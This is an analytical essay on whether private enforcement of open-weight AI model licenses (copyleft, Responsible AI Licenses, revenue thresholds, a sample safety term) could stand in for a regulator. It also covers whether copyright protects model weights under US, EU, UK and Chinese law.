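# Private License Enforcement as a Substitute for Regulating Frontier AI Models

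## What would replacing a regulator with license enforcement involve?

Governments usually control dangerous products through a regulator, a public body that writes rules, inspects the firms they cover and penalizes those that break them. Some writers have proposed a private alternative for artificial intelligence. A model's developer would attach a license that forbids dangerous uses or requires certain safeguards, and a private organization would pursue people who break its terms. The idea matters most for frontier models, the most capable at a given time, when their developers publish them for anyone to download.

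### Weights and the people who handle them

Current AI models are stored as very large files of numbers. Training is a long and expensive process in which computers adjust these numbers using huge amounts of data. The finished numbers, which engineers call weights, determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in October 2026, has about three trillion parameters (a broader term for such numbers), according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

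A developer that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on machines it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet. It can log those requests, refuse them, close an account, or change the model for every user at once. Publishing the weights ends that control, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says open-weight models have "no undo button". Anyone who downloads the weights can run them on their own hardware, where the developer can't monitor their use, and can copy and share them indefinitely.

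The built-in safeguards are fragile too. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is encoded in the weights the user now holds, and the user can remove it cheaply by fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on new examples. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while fine-tuning for harmless purposes, and that standard tests often miss the change. An enforcer of safety terms would therefore have to deal with careless users as well as malicious ones.

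Several parties can stand between a model's developer and its users. The licensor publishes the weights and chooses the license. A model host, such as Hugging Face, stores the weights and distributes them to anyone who asks. A modifier fine-tunes the model and may upload the result under a new name. A deployer runs some version of the model, for its own use or for customers, perhaps on computers rented from a cloud company. One firm can play several of these roles, and a deployer may never have dealt with the licensor.

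Developers can have good commercial reasons to want such a chain. Three days after Moonshot unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organizations host and modify the model, spreading it far beyond Moonshot's own machines. But the licensor would then know less about who runs its model and for what purpose.

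### How good the downloadable models are

In late 2026, open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, close enough for people to care about their licenses. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each leading open-weight model's lag by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached its benchmark score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison excludes any stronger models that the closed laboratories have built but not released.

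Other measurements put open models further behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own capability index, found an average lag of four months from January 2026 into the spring. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests probably deserve more weight because developers cannot have trained their models on the questions. Even by the longest of these estimates, a capability found only in closed models today would be available for download within a year.

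A regulator can order a closed laboratory to withdraw a model, but no order can recall weights after they are published. The license matters because it is one of the few restraints that can be distributed with them. The leading open-weight model is Chinese, so a company in China chooses its license terms. A private enforcer elsewhere could act only if that company included safety terms in the license and the enforcer had its own right to enforce them.

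### Licenses, contracts and statutes

Copyright lets the owner of a work stop other people from copying it, distributing it or making new works from it, and a copyright license permits these acts on terms the owner chooses. Eben Moglen was for years the lawyer who enforced the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known free software license, for the Free Software Foundation, the nonprofit that publishes it. Moglen (2001) argued that a user must stay within such a license, whether or not she ever promised to, because she has no right to act outside it.

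A contract generally binds only the parties who agreed to it, and each can hold the other to its promises. A legislature can pass a statute without owning anything or getting the consent of the people it covers, and the statute binds them even if they have never heard of it.

Many documents called licenses mix permission with contract. Moglen gives the example of software whose terms forbid the buyer to decompile it (reconstruct readable code from the finished program). He writes that copyright law contains no such ban, so the seller has to obtain it by agreement. A clause that forbids using a model to plan a cyberattack might likewise limit the permission, or it might be a promise that binds only those who made it. An enforcer's powers depend heavily on which of these it is.

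Copyleft keeps an owner's terms attached to a work as it passes from one person to the next. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* starts with a programmer who wants everyone to be free to use and change a program. If she gives up her copyright, a middleman can alter the program and sell the result as a closed product. So she keeps the copyright and lets everyone copy, change and redistribute the program, but only if they pass it on under the same terms.

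Suppose Alice writes a program, Bob improves it and Carol gets a copy from Bob. Bob needs Alice's permission to distribute anything built on her code, and he has that permission only if Carol receives the same freedoms he did. If he withholds them, he infringes Alice's copyright, and she can act against him even if they have never met. Under the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007), Bob must license his whole modified program this way, including the parts he wrote himself.

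The GPL is an inexact model for an AI safety license because its main duties begin only when someone passes on a copy of the program. It deliberately lets people run the program and change it privately without conditions, and letting customers use the program over a network does not count as passing on a copy. A company could serve millions of people from a modified GPL program on its own machines and owe them no source code. (A related license, the GNU Affero GPL, does require the company to offer them the source.) Much of the danger of an AI model lies in running it, so a safety license would have to bind even deployers who never redistribute the model.

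Moglen attributed the GPL's strength to how little it requires of licensees, whereas a license full of safety duties would require much more. It would also need an underlying legal right to enforce, and whether copyright covers model weights is disputed.

### The "viral license" proposal

*A Viral License for AI Safety*, an essay by Vendrov and Kozak on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the detailed case for the idea and predates a similar academic proposal from 2023. Their model is the GPL, which requires any work built on licensed material to carry the same license. They observe that most AI research projects build on existing code or models trained by others, and that nearly all of this material is released under permissive licenses, which allow almost any reuse. They argue that if most of it instead carried a license requiring safety practices, the developers of the first artificial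 general intelligence (a system with broadly human-level abilities) would be more likely to follow those practices.

The draft clauses vary widely. One would require anyone who builds on the code or the models to publish the results under the same license or a more restrictive one. Others would require developers to accept some form of outside audit and follow a fixed list of practices such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures. Before releasing a new model, a developer might have to show it to an external safety researcher or warn the community a week ahead. Other clauses would make very successful companies share part of their earnings, or commit a developer to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence.

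A court could easily determine whether a company had given a week's warning, but it would find it much harder to judge whether the company had followed the essay's broad principles, such as upholding "user agency". Vendrov and Kozak want both kinds of term, clearly separated. A commenter on the essay doubted that anyone could make the principles clear enough for a company's lawyer to tell whether the company was obeying them.

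Safety knowledge changes quickly, so a license written today will lack measures invented later. The GPL's method of updating its terms works well for adding freedoms but badly for adding duties. Programmers commonly release their work under a given version of the GPL "or any later version", and the Free Software Foundation publishes new versions from time to time. As the Foundation describes it, the clause allows users to choose a newer version, and a user who prefers the old terms can keep them. A deployer who finds version 2 of a safety license burdensome would therefore stay on version 1.

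Vendrov and Kozak acknowledge the difficulty and suggest a stricter clause that would make material licensed under any version enforceable under the latest one. If a new kind of attack on models appeared, the license's publisher could add a duty to test for it, and the duty would apply to everyone deploying a model already released under the license. This part of the proposal comes closest to a regulator's power to make rules. They concede that the clause would probably reduce adoption and complicate enforcement, perhaps so much that it would be impractical. One commenter on the essay wrote that companies may feel they are handing too much control over their future to a third party.

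Free-software developers have had a milder version of this worry for years. *The problematic GPL "or later" clause* (2021) raises the concern that the Free Software Foundation might collapse and that an intellectual-property troll, a firm that acquires rights to extract money from them, might buy its assets and publish a new GPL. Under the existing clause, a hostile publisher could do harm mostly by loosening the terms, since nobody has to accept tighter ones. Under the mandatory clause, it could impose any terms it liked on everyone downstream, so it matters far more who controls the publisher.

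Vendrov and Kozak suggest that a committee of respected people from AI safety and policy judge violations. The committee could maintain an automated benchmark instead of deciding every case by hand. Courts would be the last resort. Vendrov and Kozak call for an organization with the resources to sue violators, but they admit that lawsuits would not deter actors beyond the legal system's reach, such as states.

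The strongest objection in the discussion below the essay concerns adoption. One commenter pointed out that large companies avoid GPL software and write their own substitutes, and asked why they would accept a safety license. The reply was that the GPL threatens a company's whole proprietary business, whereas most safety clauses add only a small overhead. That is plausible for a week's notice but much less so for the mandatory update clause. Current practice also favors the objection. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 carried permissive licenses.

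### From a license to a private regulator

A later proposal, Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE), gives the enforcer a much larger role. Legal scholars Cason Schmit and Jennifer Wagner described it in Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (2023). Developers would release models and training data under copyleft terms with ethical conditions, and a single body would hold the enforcement rights under all those licenses. It could fine offenders, issue guidance, announce recalls of harmful models and reward whistleblowers. Schmit and Wagner argue that this body could adapt faster than legislation, but they leave open who would sit on it and where it would reside.

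They also present CAITE as a complement to government, and suggest that public regulators might consider compliance with it in their own decisions. Under the bolder idea examined here, the private body would do the regulator's work alone. For example, a developer might publish weights on terms that require every deployer to keep a safety filter in place, and assign some or all of its rights to a foundation. If someone then removes the filter and uploads the modified model, and a company uses that version to serve its customers, the foundation would have to learn of this, identify the company, show that the term binds it, find a court with jurisdiction over it and pay for the case, ideally before anyone is harmed.

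A fair comparison also needs an account of what regulators are for. Six jobs will serve as the yardstick:

1. Make binding rules: set duties that people must follow whether or not they agreed to them, and revise those duties as the risks change.
2. Cover everyone: apply the rules to all who carry on the activity, including those who would rather stay outside.
3. Obtain information: require companies to hand over records, report incidents and open their systems to inspection, even before anyone has shown a breach.
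4. Stop dangerous conduct in time: halt an activity before the harm occurs, or at least before it spreads.
5. Punish: impose penalties heavy enough that breaking the rules does not pay, even for an offender who runs a good chance of escaping notice.
6. Answer to the public: explain and defend its decisions, including decisions not to act, before courts, legislatures and the people they affect.

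## What do open-weight model licenses require of deployers?

A private enforcer can act only on the terms a licensor has written, and most open-weight licenses contain little about safety. Many allow any use. Others forbid a list of harmful uses, and several recent ones restrict how large companies can make money from the model. Very few require deployers to test the model, monitor its users or keep its safeguards running.

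### Permissive licenses

The MIT license's standard wording, which appears in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, lets anyone with a copy "deal in the Software without restriction". Almost the only requirement is that people who pass on copies keep the copyright and permission notices. Apache 2.0, whose text accompanies many models on Hugging Face, requires a little more. Anyone who redistributes the model must include the license, keep the existing credits and make sure changed files "carry prominent notices" of the change.

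The change notice helps safety somewhat, because the next recipient learns that someone has altered the model. But someone who trains away a model's refusals does not have to describe what changed, and does not have to give any notice unless they redistribute the model.

A developer can't easily restrict how an Apache-licensed model is used by publishing a separate list of banned uses. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for such a list, because it grants broad rights of use and already sets out every condition on redistribution. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the popular models in their study, and most carried Apache 2.0. Alibaba had published a usage policy elsewhere, but the models' documentation pages didn't mention it, so a deployer could read everything that came with a model without learning that the policy existed.

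Developers who restrict uses also lose the valuable "open source" label. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the best-known definition of open source, rejects licenses that bar use in a particular field, so a license that bans weapons work does not qualify.

### Licenses that forbid harmful uses

The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) initiative began in 2019 to promote licenses that prohibit certain uses. The initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL as a license that restricts certain uses and requires everyone downstream to pass on at least the same restrictions. The "Open" versions are free of charge and let licensees release modified versions on whatever other terms they like. OpenRAIL-M applies the restrictions to the model itself.

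BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, worked with the initiative on an early example. The license's terms for derivatives cover both fine-tuned versions and models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an old one, so on paper the flow-down clause applies broadly.

A RAIL passes on its terms much as a copyleft license does, except that the terms are restrictions rather than freedoms. The two are hard to combine because the GPL forbids people to add restrictions. *Behavioural use licensing won't fix the negative impacts of AI* (2022) reports that the researchers who proposed this kind of licensing listed incompatibility with existing open-source licenses among the obstacles, along with the difficulty of getting developers to adopt a standard text.

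Meta and Google wrote their own use policies for their Llama and Gemma models. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2025) compares the harassment terms in these policies and the BigScience license. BigScience forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Llama's policy tells users not to "promote, incite, or facilitate the harassment" of anyone. Gemma's covers content that "may harm or promote the harm of individuals", and gives hatred and bullying as examples. Courts have long experience with defamation, but content that "may harm" somebody is much harder to define and could include an accurate news story about a fraudster.

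Some licensors also try to keep some control over a model after its release. Meta can terminate the Llama license of anyone who breaches it, and that person must then stop using the model and delete it. Under OpenRAIL-M, the licensor reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. A licensor can cite these clauses in a letter or a lawsuit, but can't use them to switch off a copy on someone else's machine.

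### Bans and positive duties

A clause that imposes a duty can let an enforcer step in earlier than one that bans a use. If a license forbids cyberattacks, a deployer breaches it only by taking part in one. If it requires a safety filter, the deployer is in breach as soon as the filter is turned off, possibly weeks before anyone is hurt.

Existing licenses rely mostly on bans. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, sorted 77 clauses from seven AI licenses and found that nearly all of them prohibit a use. Some include caveats, which can work as duties. The same group's 2025 study lists 25 common clauses, one of which forbids a system to converse with a person on its own unless that person first learns that it is a machine and consents. Another forbids automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights unless the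 deployer explains the effect and offers an appeal. Although both clauses are worded as bans, a company that wants to run a chatbot or a benefits system under them has to meet these conditions.

One of the 25 clauses treats hiding "known dangers of your system" from users as deception. None requires a deployer to test a modified model, monitor its users, report incidents to the licensor or leave a filter in place. The company in the earlier example, which serves customers with a model whose filter someone has removed, would not breach any of these clauses until someone used the model for a forbidden purpose.

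The 2022 paper that set out the framework for these licenses did include a sample clause with an active safety duty. *Behavioural use licensing won't fix the negative impacts of AI* quotes it as requiring a licensee who discovers that the technology is unintentionally spreading lies or propaganda to "put in place countermeasures, including human agents". This is closer to what a regulator might demand. But the duty starts only when the licensee discovers the problem, so a company can avoid it by not looking, unless the license also requires monitoring.

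Deployers may still monitor usage and guard against inappropriate content for their own reasons. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, lists both among the tasks of an organization that runs a model itself. No outside provider is there to do them. A company that does them badly may have trouble with customers or the law, but if its license contains only prohibitions, it isn't liable to the licensor for the lapse.

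### How many models carry use restrictions

In a 2025 study, McDuff and colleagues checked about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found that almost 650,000 had a license. Of these, 12.1% had a license with use restrictions and 61.5% had an ordinary open-source license.

The study describes adoption as increasing, but this is true only of the number of models, not their share. In January 2024, the group had counted 41,700 models under RAILs, or 24.0% of those with a license. The 2025 percentage works out at roughly 78,000 models, which is nearly double the number but half the share. The share would have fallen further if the 2025 category had not also included licenses such as Llama's, which the earlier count kept separate.

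Such a count gives an abandoned student project the same weight as Llama. The 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues studied are a better guide to what deployers use. Of these, 61.4% had permissive licenses and 17.8% had custom licenses that incorporate a use policy. Another 3.4% were Gemma models, which had a separate use policy mentioned on their pages. So about one popular model in five came with use restrictions that a deployer could find. Another 15% had no explicit license.

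These figures probably overstate how many deployers see a restriction, because license terms can disappear when people modify models and upload them again. Neither study measured whether deployers obey the terms. McDuff and colleagues say tools for tracking compliance are urgently needed.

### Who has to enforce a RAIL?

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, a critique of the license's drafting, lawyer Kyle Mitchell considers a case where BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass a stranger online. Mitchell could not tell from the license whether the victim or BigScience could sue the harasser, whether the company that improved the model had to act, or whether BigScience could sue that company for doing nothing.

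Two sentences cause the trouble. One provides that the use restrictions "MUST be included as an enforceable provision by You" in any agreement covering the model. An intermediary company must therefore make the restrictions enforceable, but the sentence doesn't specify who may enforce them or require anyone to try. Under the other sentence, licensees must "require all of Your users" to comply. Mitchell would have preferred that users "agree to" comply, because lawyers associate that phrase with a contract. Mitchell could argue that "require" means putting a line in the terms of service, or that it means threatening violators or even suing them.

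A flow-down clause can carry the restrictions all the way to the end user and still leave nobody responsible for enforcing them, which is a serious gap if licenses are meant to replace a regulator. Mitchell thinks better drafting could close much of this gap. A stronger license would clearly bind users, require developers in the middle of the chain to enforce the terms and report suspected violations back up the chain, and let people harmed by a violation enforce the terms themselves. Mitchell adds that a credible legal threat can deter people without a lawsuit, at least if they could be found and held to account.

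The researchers behind RAILs have focused on a different problem, the spread of slightly different licenses. For the 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues interviewed four people who had released projects under such licenses. One said that licensing was "not our expertise", and another that it is hard to tell "license A and B" apart. The group proposes "standardized customization", in which developers choose from a shared set of clauses. They argue that this would reduce confusion and still let developers fit a license to their model. For example, a translation system with a high error rate may be fine for leisure but dangerous for medical or legal documents, and it is hard to draw that distinction for each system in a general law. They also expect licenses to fill gaps while legislation catches up.

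They built an online generator to put this into practice, with ten mandatory clauses and fifteen optional ones. Users created 308 licenses in 14 months. No optional clause appeared in more than a quarter of them, and only 19% included a ban on spreading malware. Many developers seem to accept whatever the template gives them, which is a good argument for standard terms, because a well-drafted duty in the mandatory part would appear in every license without each developer having to think of it. But if the template doesn't make clear who must enforce the restrictions, every license made from it will have the same gap.

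### What licensors choose to protect

Licensors write much more precise terms when their own revenue is at stake. Moonshot AI's July 2026 license for Kimi K3 defines "Model as a Service" as giving third parties access to the model with control over its inputs, parameters or training data. The definition excludes products that only include the model as a feature and services that only relay requests to someone else's machines. A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it or any of its affiliates runs a Model as a Service business and the group's total revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 consecutive months.

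Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must also display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. The license's only sentence on conduct requires use of the model to "comply with applicable laws and regulations". The license has no list of banned uses, no duty to keep any safeguard, no termination clause, and no procedure for updating the terms. Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt from both commercial rules, which makes sense for a license about revenue but would be a large gap in one about safety.

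These commercial terms have tightened quickly. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a list of awkward model licenses, notes that Moonshot's July 2025 license for Kimi K2 added only the display rule to the MIT text. In December 2025, the French company Mistral went further with its license for Devstral 2, a coding model. That license gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, and the exclusion covers modified versions, including those from third parties.

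Moonshot's threshold is also fairly easy to check. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (roughly, "Open-source models no longer want everyone to use them for free", 2026) points out that the test is based on a company's whole revenue, regardless of how much comes from Kimi. A startup that earns $19 million, all of it from selling access to models, stays below the threshold, while a large cloud company may exceed it on its first day of offering K3. An enforcer could often check this from published accounts, without seeing any conversations with the model.

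Alibaba adopted a similar rule for its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, businesses that sell access to the model or run an "AI work assistant" on it need a separate license once their total revenue passes $50 million in 12 months. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B stayed under Apache 2.0.

DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, kept the MIT license for its V4-Pro model and, as Huxiu reports, raised the peak-hour price of its own hosted service by 350%. Some of its earlier models, including V3, carried use restrictions, so its licensing has become looser on safety. Competition probably encourages such changes. Willison wrote in April 2025 that Llama's license was becoming a liability for Meta because it was just restrictive enough to send developers to a rival model.

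Revenue clauses might still help an enforcer, because they require the largest hosts to negotiate with the licensor. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* describes Moonshot's early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over as much as 30% of what they earn from K3. Open questions included what usage data Moonshot would receive and how the sales would be audited. A safety enforcer would want similar rights, and a licensor could ask for a safety filter or incident reports in the same agreement. But only businesses above the threshold would have to negotiate, so this would not reach someone running K3 on rented machines to write malware.

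### A model safety term

A licensor who wanted to give a private enforcer more to work with could borrow from all of this. It could define its duties as exactly as Moonshot defines a hosting business, and add the reporting duty and clear right to enforce that Mitchell found missing. The result might be a model safety term like this one, with a foundation as the enforcer:

1. Anyone who runs the model or a modified version, for themselves or for others, must pass every request and answer through the safety filter that the licensor published with the model. A substitute filter is acceptable if it scores at least as well on the licensor's public test.
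2. Before giving others a modified version, or access to one, a deployer must run the licensor's public refusal test on it and publish the score.
3. A deployer who learns that someone has used the model to cause serious harm must tell the foundation within 72 hours.
4. Nobody may use the model to plan or carry out a cyberattack.
5. Anyone who passes on a copy must first get the recipient to agree to this whole term. Anyone who provides access as a service must get customers to agree to clause 4.
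6. Permission to copy, change and run the model depends on compliance with clauses 1 to 5. The foundation may enforce them against anyone who has agreed to them.

The clauses differ considerably in clarity, in how well they carry over to downstream users, and in how easily an outsider could check compliance.

| Clause | Vagueness | Flow-down | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Filter | Low. The public test settles whether a substitute is good enough. | Follows every copy, as long as clause 5 works. | Testers can probe a public service but can't see into a private one. |
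| 2. Test | Fairly low, though "modified" might include trivial changes such as compressing the weights. | Each modifier must test its own version. | Anyone can see whether a score is public. Checking that it is honest requires access to the model. |
| 3. Report | High. People will disagree about "serious harm" and about when a deployer "learns" of it. | Reports go straight to the foundation, so a silent middleman can't block them. | Poor. The foundation would have to prove what the deployer knew. |
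| 4. Ban | Moderate. Security testers stage attacks with the owner's consent, and the clause doesn't exempt them. | Reaches customers of a service as well as people with copies. | Poor. The breach may surface only after an attack, and investigators may never connect it to the model. |
| 5. Passing on | Low. | Breaks down once one person shares a copy without the term. | Good for public uploads, poor for private transfers. |
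| 6. Enforcement | Low in wording, though a court may not give it the effect the licensor intends. | Names one enforcer for the whole chain, which OpenRAIL-M does not do. | Needs no monitoring of its own, but the foundation must show that the deployer agreed. |

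## Does copyright protect model weights?

The last clause of the model safety term makes permission to copy, change and run the model depend on obeying the rest of the term. The threat of losing that permission works only if people need it. If copyright covers the weights, anyone who copies them without a valid license infringes, including a company that has never heard of the foundation or its term. Otherwise, the foundation has only contract claims, and only against people who agreed to the term.

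The difference matters when people get a model from an unofficial source. People who download Llama from Meta's repository must click to accept the license. But *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) points out that users regularly re-upload open-weight models with the license changed or missing. Someone who downloads one of those copies may not have agreed to a contract with anyone.

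Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, conclude that US copyright probably doesn't cover model weights. Their two main objections concern authorship and function, and a developer would have to overcome both.

### Who is the author?

The US Copyright Office registers only works with a human author. In guidance from March 2023, it compared prompts for an AI system to "instructions to a commissioned artist" and treated the system's output as unprotected. A person must have had "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its expressive elements. The Office kept this position in a January 2025 report, concluding that prompts alone don't give a user enough control.

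The courts have backed the basic rule. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture, naming his AI system as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training. A developer who wants a model with a particular political outlook collects texts that share it and trains the model until its answers shift. No one decides that a given weight should be 0.1 rather than 0.2. Henderson and Lemley consider this control at least as abstract as a prompter's control over a picture.

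The best argument for developers' authorship of model weights is an analogy to photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed him and arranged the costume and light, although the camera made the image. Developers also make many skilled choices before the automated part of training begins. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, a legal commentary on EU law, raises the similar possibility that high-level control of training might be enough for authorship. It adds that the result is often unpredictable and impossible to interpret, which weakens the link between the person and the work. Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, call the question open. *Thaler* doesn't settle it either, since Thaler claimed no human contribution and the court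 didn't need to decide how much would suffice.

The comparison with photography probably helps developers less than it seems to. The photographer had a picture in mind and his choices are visible in the print, but nobody at an AI company plans a particular set of weights. Two training runs that use the same data but start from different random numbers end with different weights and similar behavior. The developer's choices show up mainly in what the model does, and copyright doesn't protect function.

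Fine-tuning makes a better case. Suppose a company's writers compose several thousand sample conversations to give a model a particular manner. The company plainly owns copyright in the conversations, and Franceschelli and colleagues think specialized fine-tuning datasets are more likely than general ones to qualify for protection as collections. But the company would still have to show that its writers' expression survives in the weights. This would also be an awkward foundation for a safety license, because the training that makes a model refuse requests is often exactly what a malicious user removes. (The user does have to copy it first.)

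### Are weights a kind of program?

Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, [or] method of operation", whatever form it takes. Henderson and Lemley describe weights as, in effect, the procedure a model uses to turn inputs into outputs. Courts have long refused to protect the purely functional parts of software.

They admit that these precedents don't fit perfectly. Defendants in the software cases generally copied some functional element, such as an interface, and wrote the rest themselves, whereas a deployer copies the weights whole. Copying a whole program infringes copyright, even in object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. A federal appeals court established this in 1983, in Apple's suit against a company that had copied its operating system.

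The developers' strongest analogy is to object code, which is also a long string of numbers that a machine produces, that people can't easily read, and that makes a computer do something. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code starts as text written by a programmer. The programmer chooses how to express an idea, and a compiler translates that expression into numbers. Weights have no human-written original. The training code isn't one, because the same code produces different weights when it runs on different data.

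A developer could argue instead that the weights are a program. The Copyright Act defines a program as a set of "statements or instructions" that a computer uses, directly or indirectly, to bring about a certain result. Lemley and Cooper (2026) accept in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that this definition seems to cover weights that can generate a copyrighted work. They give this point little importance because the Act doesn't connect the definition to what copyright protects.

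Classifying weights as a computer program would not settle whether copyright protects them, because a program still needs a human author. It could also give a defense to a deployer who counted as the owner of a copy, since section 117 of the Copyright Act lets such an owner make the further copies needed to run the program. Licensors usually try to prevent this by stating that they license copies and do not sell them.

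### The training data and the code

If the weights don't qualify for copyright in their own right, a developer might claim them as a version of its training dataset. The United States has no separate right in databases. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that a compilation needs some creativity in its selection or arrangement, and that hard work is no substitute. The cost of training therefore doesn't help the developer's claim, even though weights are the largest single investment in a model, according to The Leaflet's *The heart of AI is not the code, it is the weights*.

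Henderson and Lemley doubt that most datasets are creative enough for copyright protection. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and filter it automatically. Taking everything available on the internet involves little creative selection. A developer could answer that it carefully chose the proportions of code, mathematics and foreign languages. Henderson and Lemley accept that deliberate, individual filtering decisions might earn a narrow copyright in the dataset.

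That right would not extend to the model unless the model was substantially similar to the dataset. Training doesn't preserve the dataset's selection, because some examples shape the model strongly while others leave almost no trace. Authors who sued AI companies have faced the same rule when they argued that a model is a derivative work, meaning a new version of the books in its training data. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called that theory "nonsensical". A developer that claimed its weights as a derivative of its dataset would be relying on an argument that Meta had defeated.

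Copyright is more likely to protect the code supplied with a model than the weights, since people write the code. But many programs can load and run the same weights, so a deployer who disliked the license on the developer's code could use another program. If the developer deliberately made its weights incompatible with other software, Henderson and Lemley expect that people would reverse-engineer the format and write a replacement, which US law would probably allow.

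### Meta's takedown notices

As of late 2026, no US court appears to have ruled on whether a developer owns copyright in its weights. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes protection as unlikely because weights come from training rather than a human author. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, even where misuse was obvious.

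Meta came closest to testing whether copyright protects model weights in 2023. It had offered the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked within about a week. In March, Meta began sending takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) to unofficial repositories. According to Henderson and Lemley, it gave up as copies spread and people began contesting the notices.

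Meta could assert copyright without proving it because no judge reviews a DMCA claim before a lawsuit is filed. The sender of a notice states a good-faith belief that the material infringes, and a host that removes it promptly avoids liability. The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice. The host can then restore the material after ten to fourteen business days, unless the complainant sues.

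An enforcer with a doubtful copyright could therefore still get cautious hosts to comply. It could not count on compliance from someone willing to contest the claim. Suing would risk a ruling that anyone was free to copy the weights, which would weaken every other license that relied on the same right. A developer with many models might reasonably prefer to leave the question open.

### Europe and Asia

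EU copyright law protects a work if it is its author's own intellectual creation. Model weights face much the same obstacles in the EU as in the United States. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has held that expression dictated by its technical function isn't original. According to Wolters Kluwer's commentary, this is harder to overcome than the fact that no programmer wrote the weights. Each weight is a simple numerical value, which can hardly take any other form.

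The EU also gives a separate right to database makers who invest substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents, even if the database involves no creativity. For 15 years, the maker can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the contents, and a substantial new investment can start a new term.

Wolters Kluwer argues for applying this right to weights. A database must be a collection of independent items, arranged systematically and individually accessible. A single weight means nothing to a human reader, but the CJEU has ruled that a topographical map can qualify, and that an item's value depends on what it is worth to anyone interested in it. The investment requirement is harder to meet, because it counts money spent on collecting existing material but not on creating new material, and training looks like creation. The commentary responds that training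 organizes information already present in the data. That seems strained, since the values in the file did not exist as a collection until training produced them.

If the argument did succeed, the right would be useful to a license enforcer because it would cover fine-tuned versions that kept a substantial part of the original weights, and it would bind people who had not agreed to any license. But only makers based in the EU can hold it. Mistral could qualify, while Moonshot, Alibaba, Meta and Amazon could not.

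The CJEU set another limit in a 2021 case about job advertisements, holding that extraction or reuse infringes only if it threatens the maker's chance of recovering its investment. A deployer who uses a free model for fraud greatly harms the victims but may not harm the developer's investment.

Section 9(3) of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 might solve the authorship problem. Under it, the author of a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. The company that organized a training run easily fits that description. It would still have to show that a file of weights is a literary work, perhaps as a program or a table, and that it is original. British courts have adopted the EU's test of originality, which requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation. That test is hard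 to apply to a work that by definition has no human author. The rule may also be repealed. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government favored removing it unless someone produced evidence of its benefits.

Chinese courts have been more generous to people who use AI. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognized copyright in a picture made with Stable Diffusion because the user's choice of prompts and settings reflected his own judgment. A developer might argue that its training choices deserve the same treatment, though the case concerned a visible image rather than model weights.

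A later Chinese case dealt directly with a model. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, sued the company behind a rival camera app over a model that turned photographs into cartoons. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling that using Douyin's model structure and parameters was unfair competition. This kind of claim needs neither a human author nor a contract. But it concerns a business that gains unfairly from a competitor's investment, and a developer that had published its weights for everyone would have difficulty complaining that people used them. A foundation that competes with nobody would have even more difficulty.

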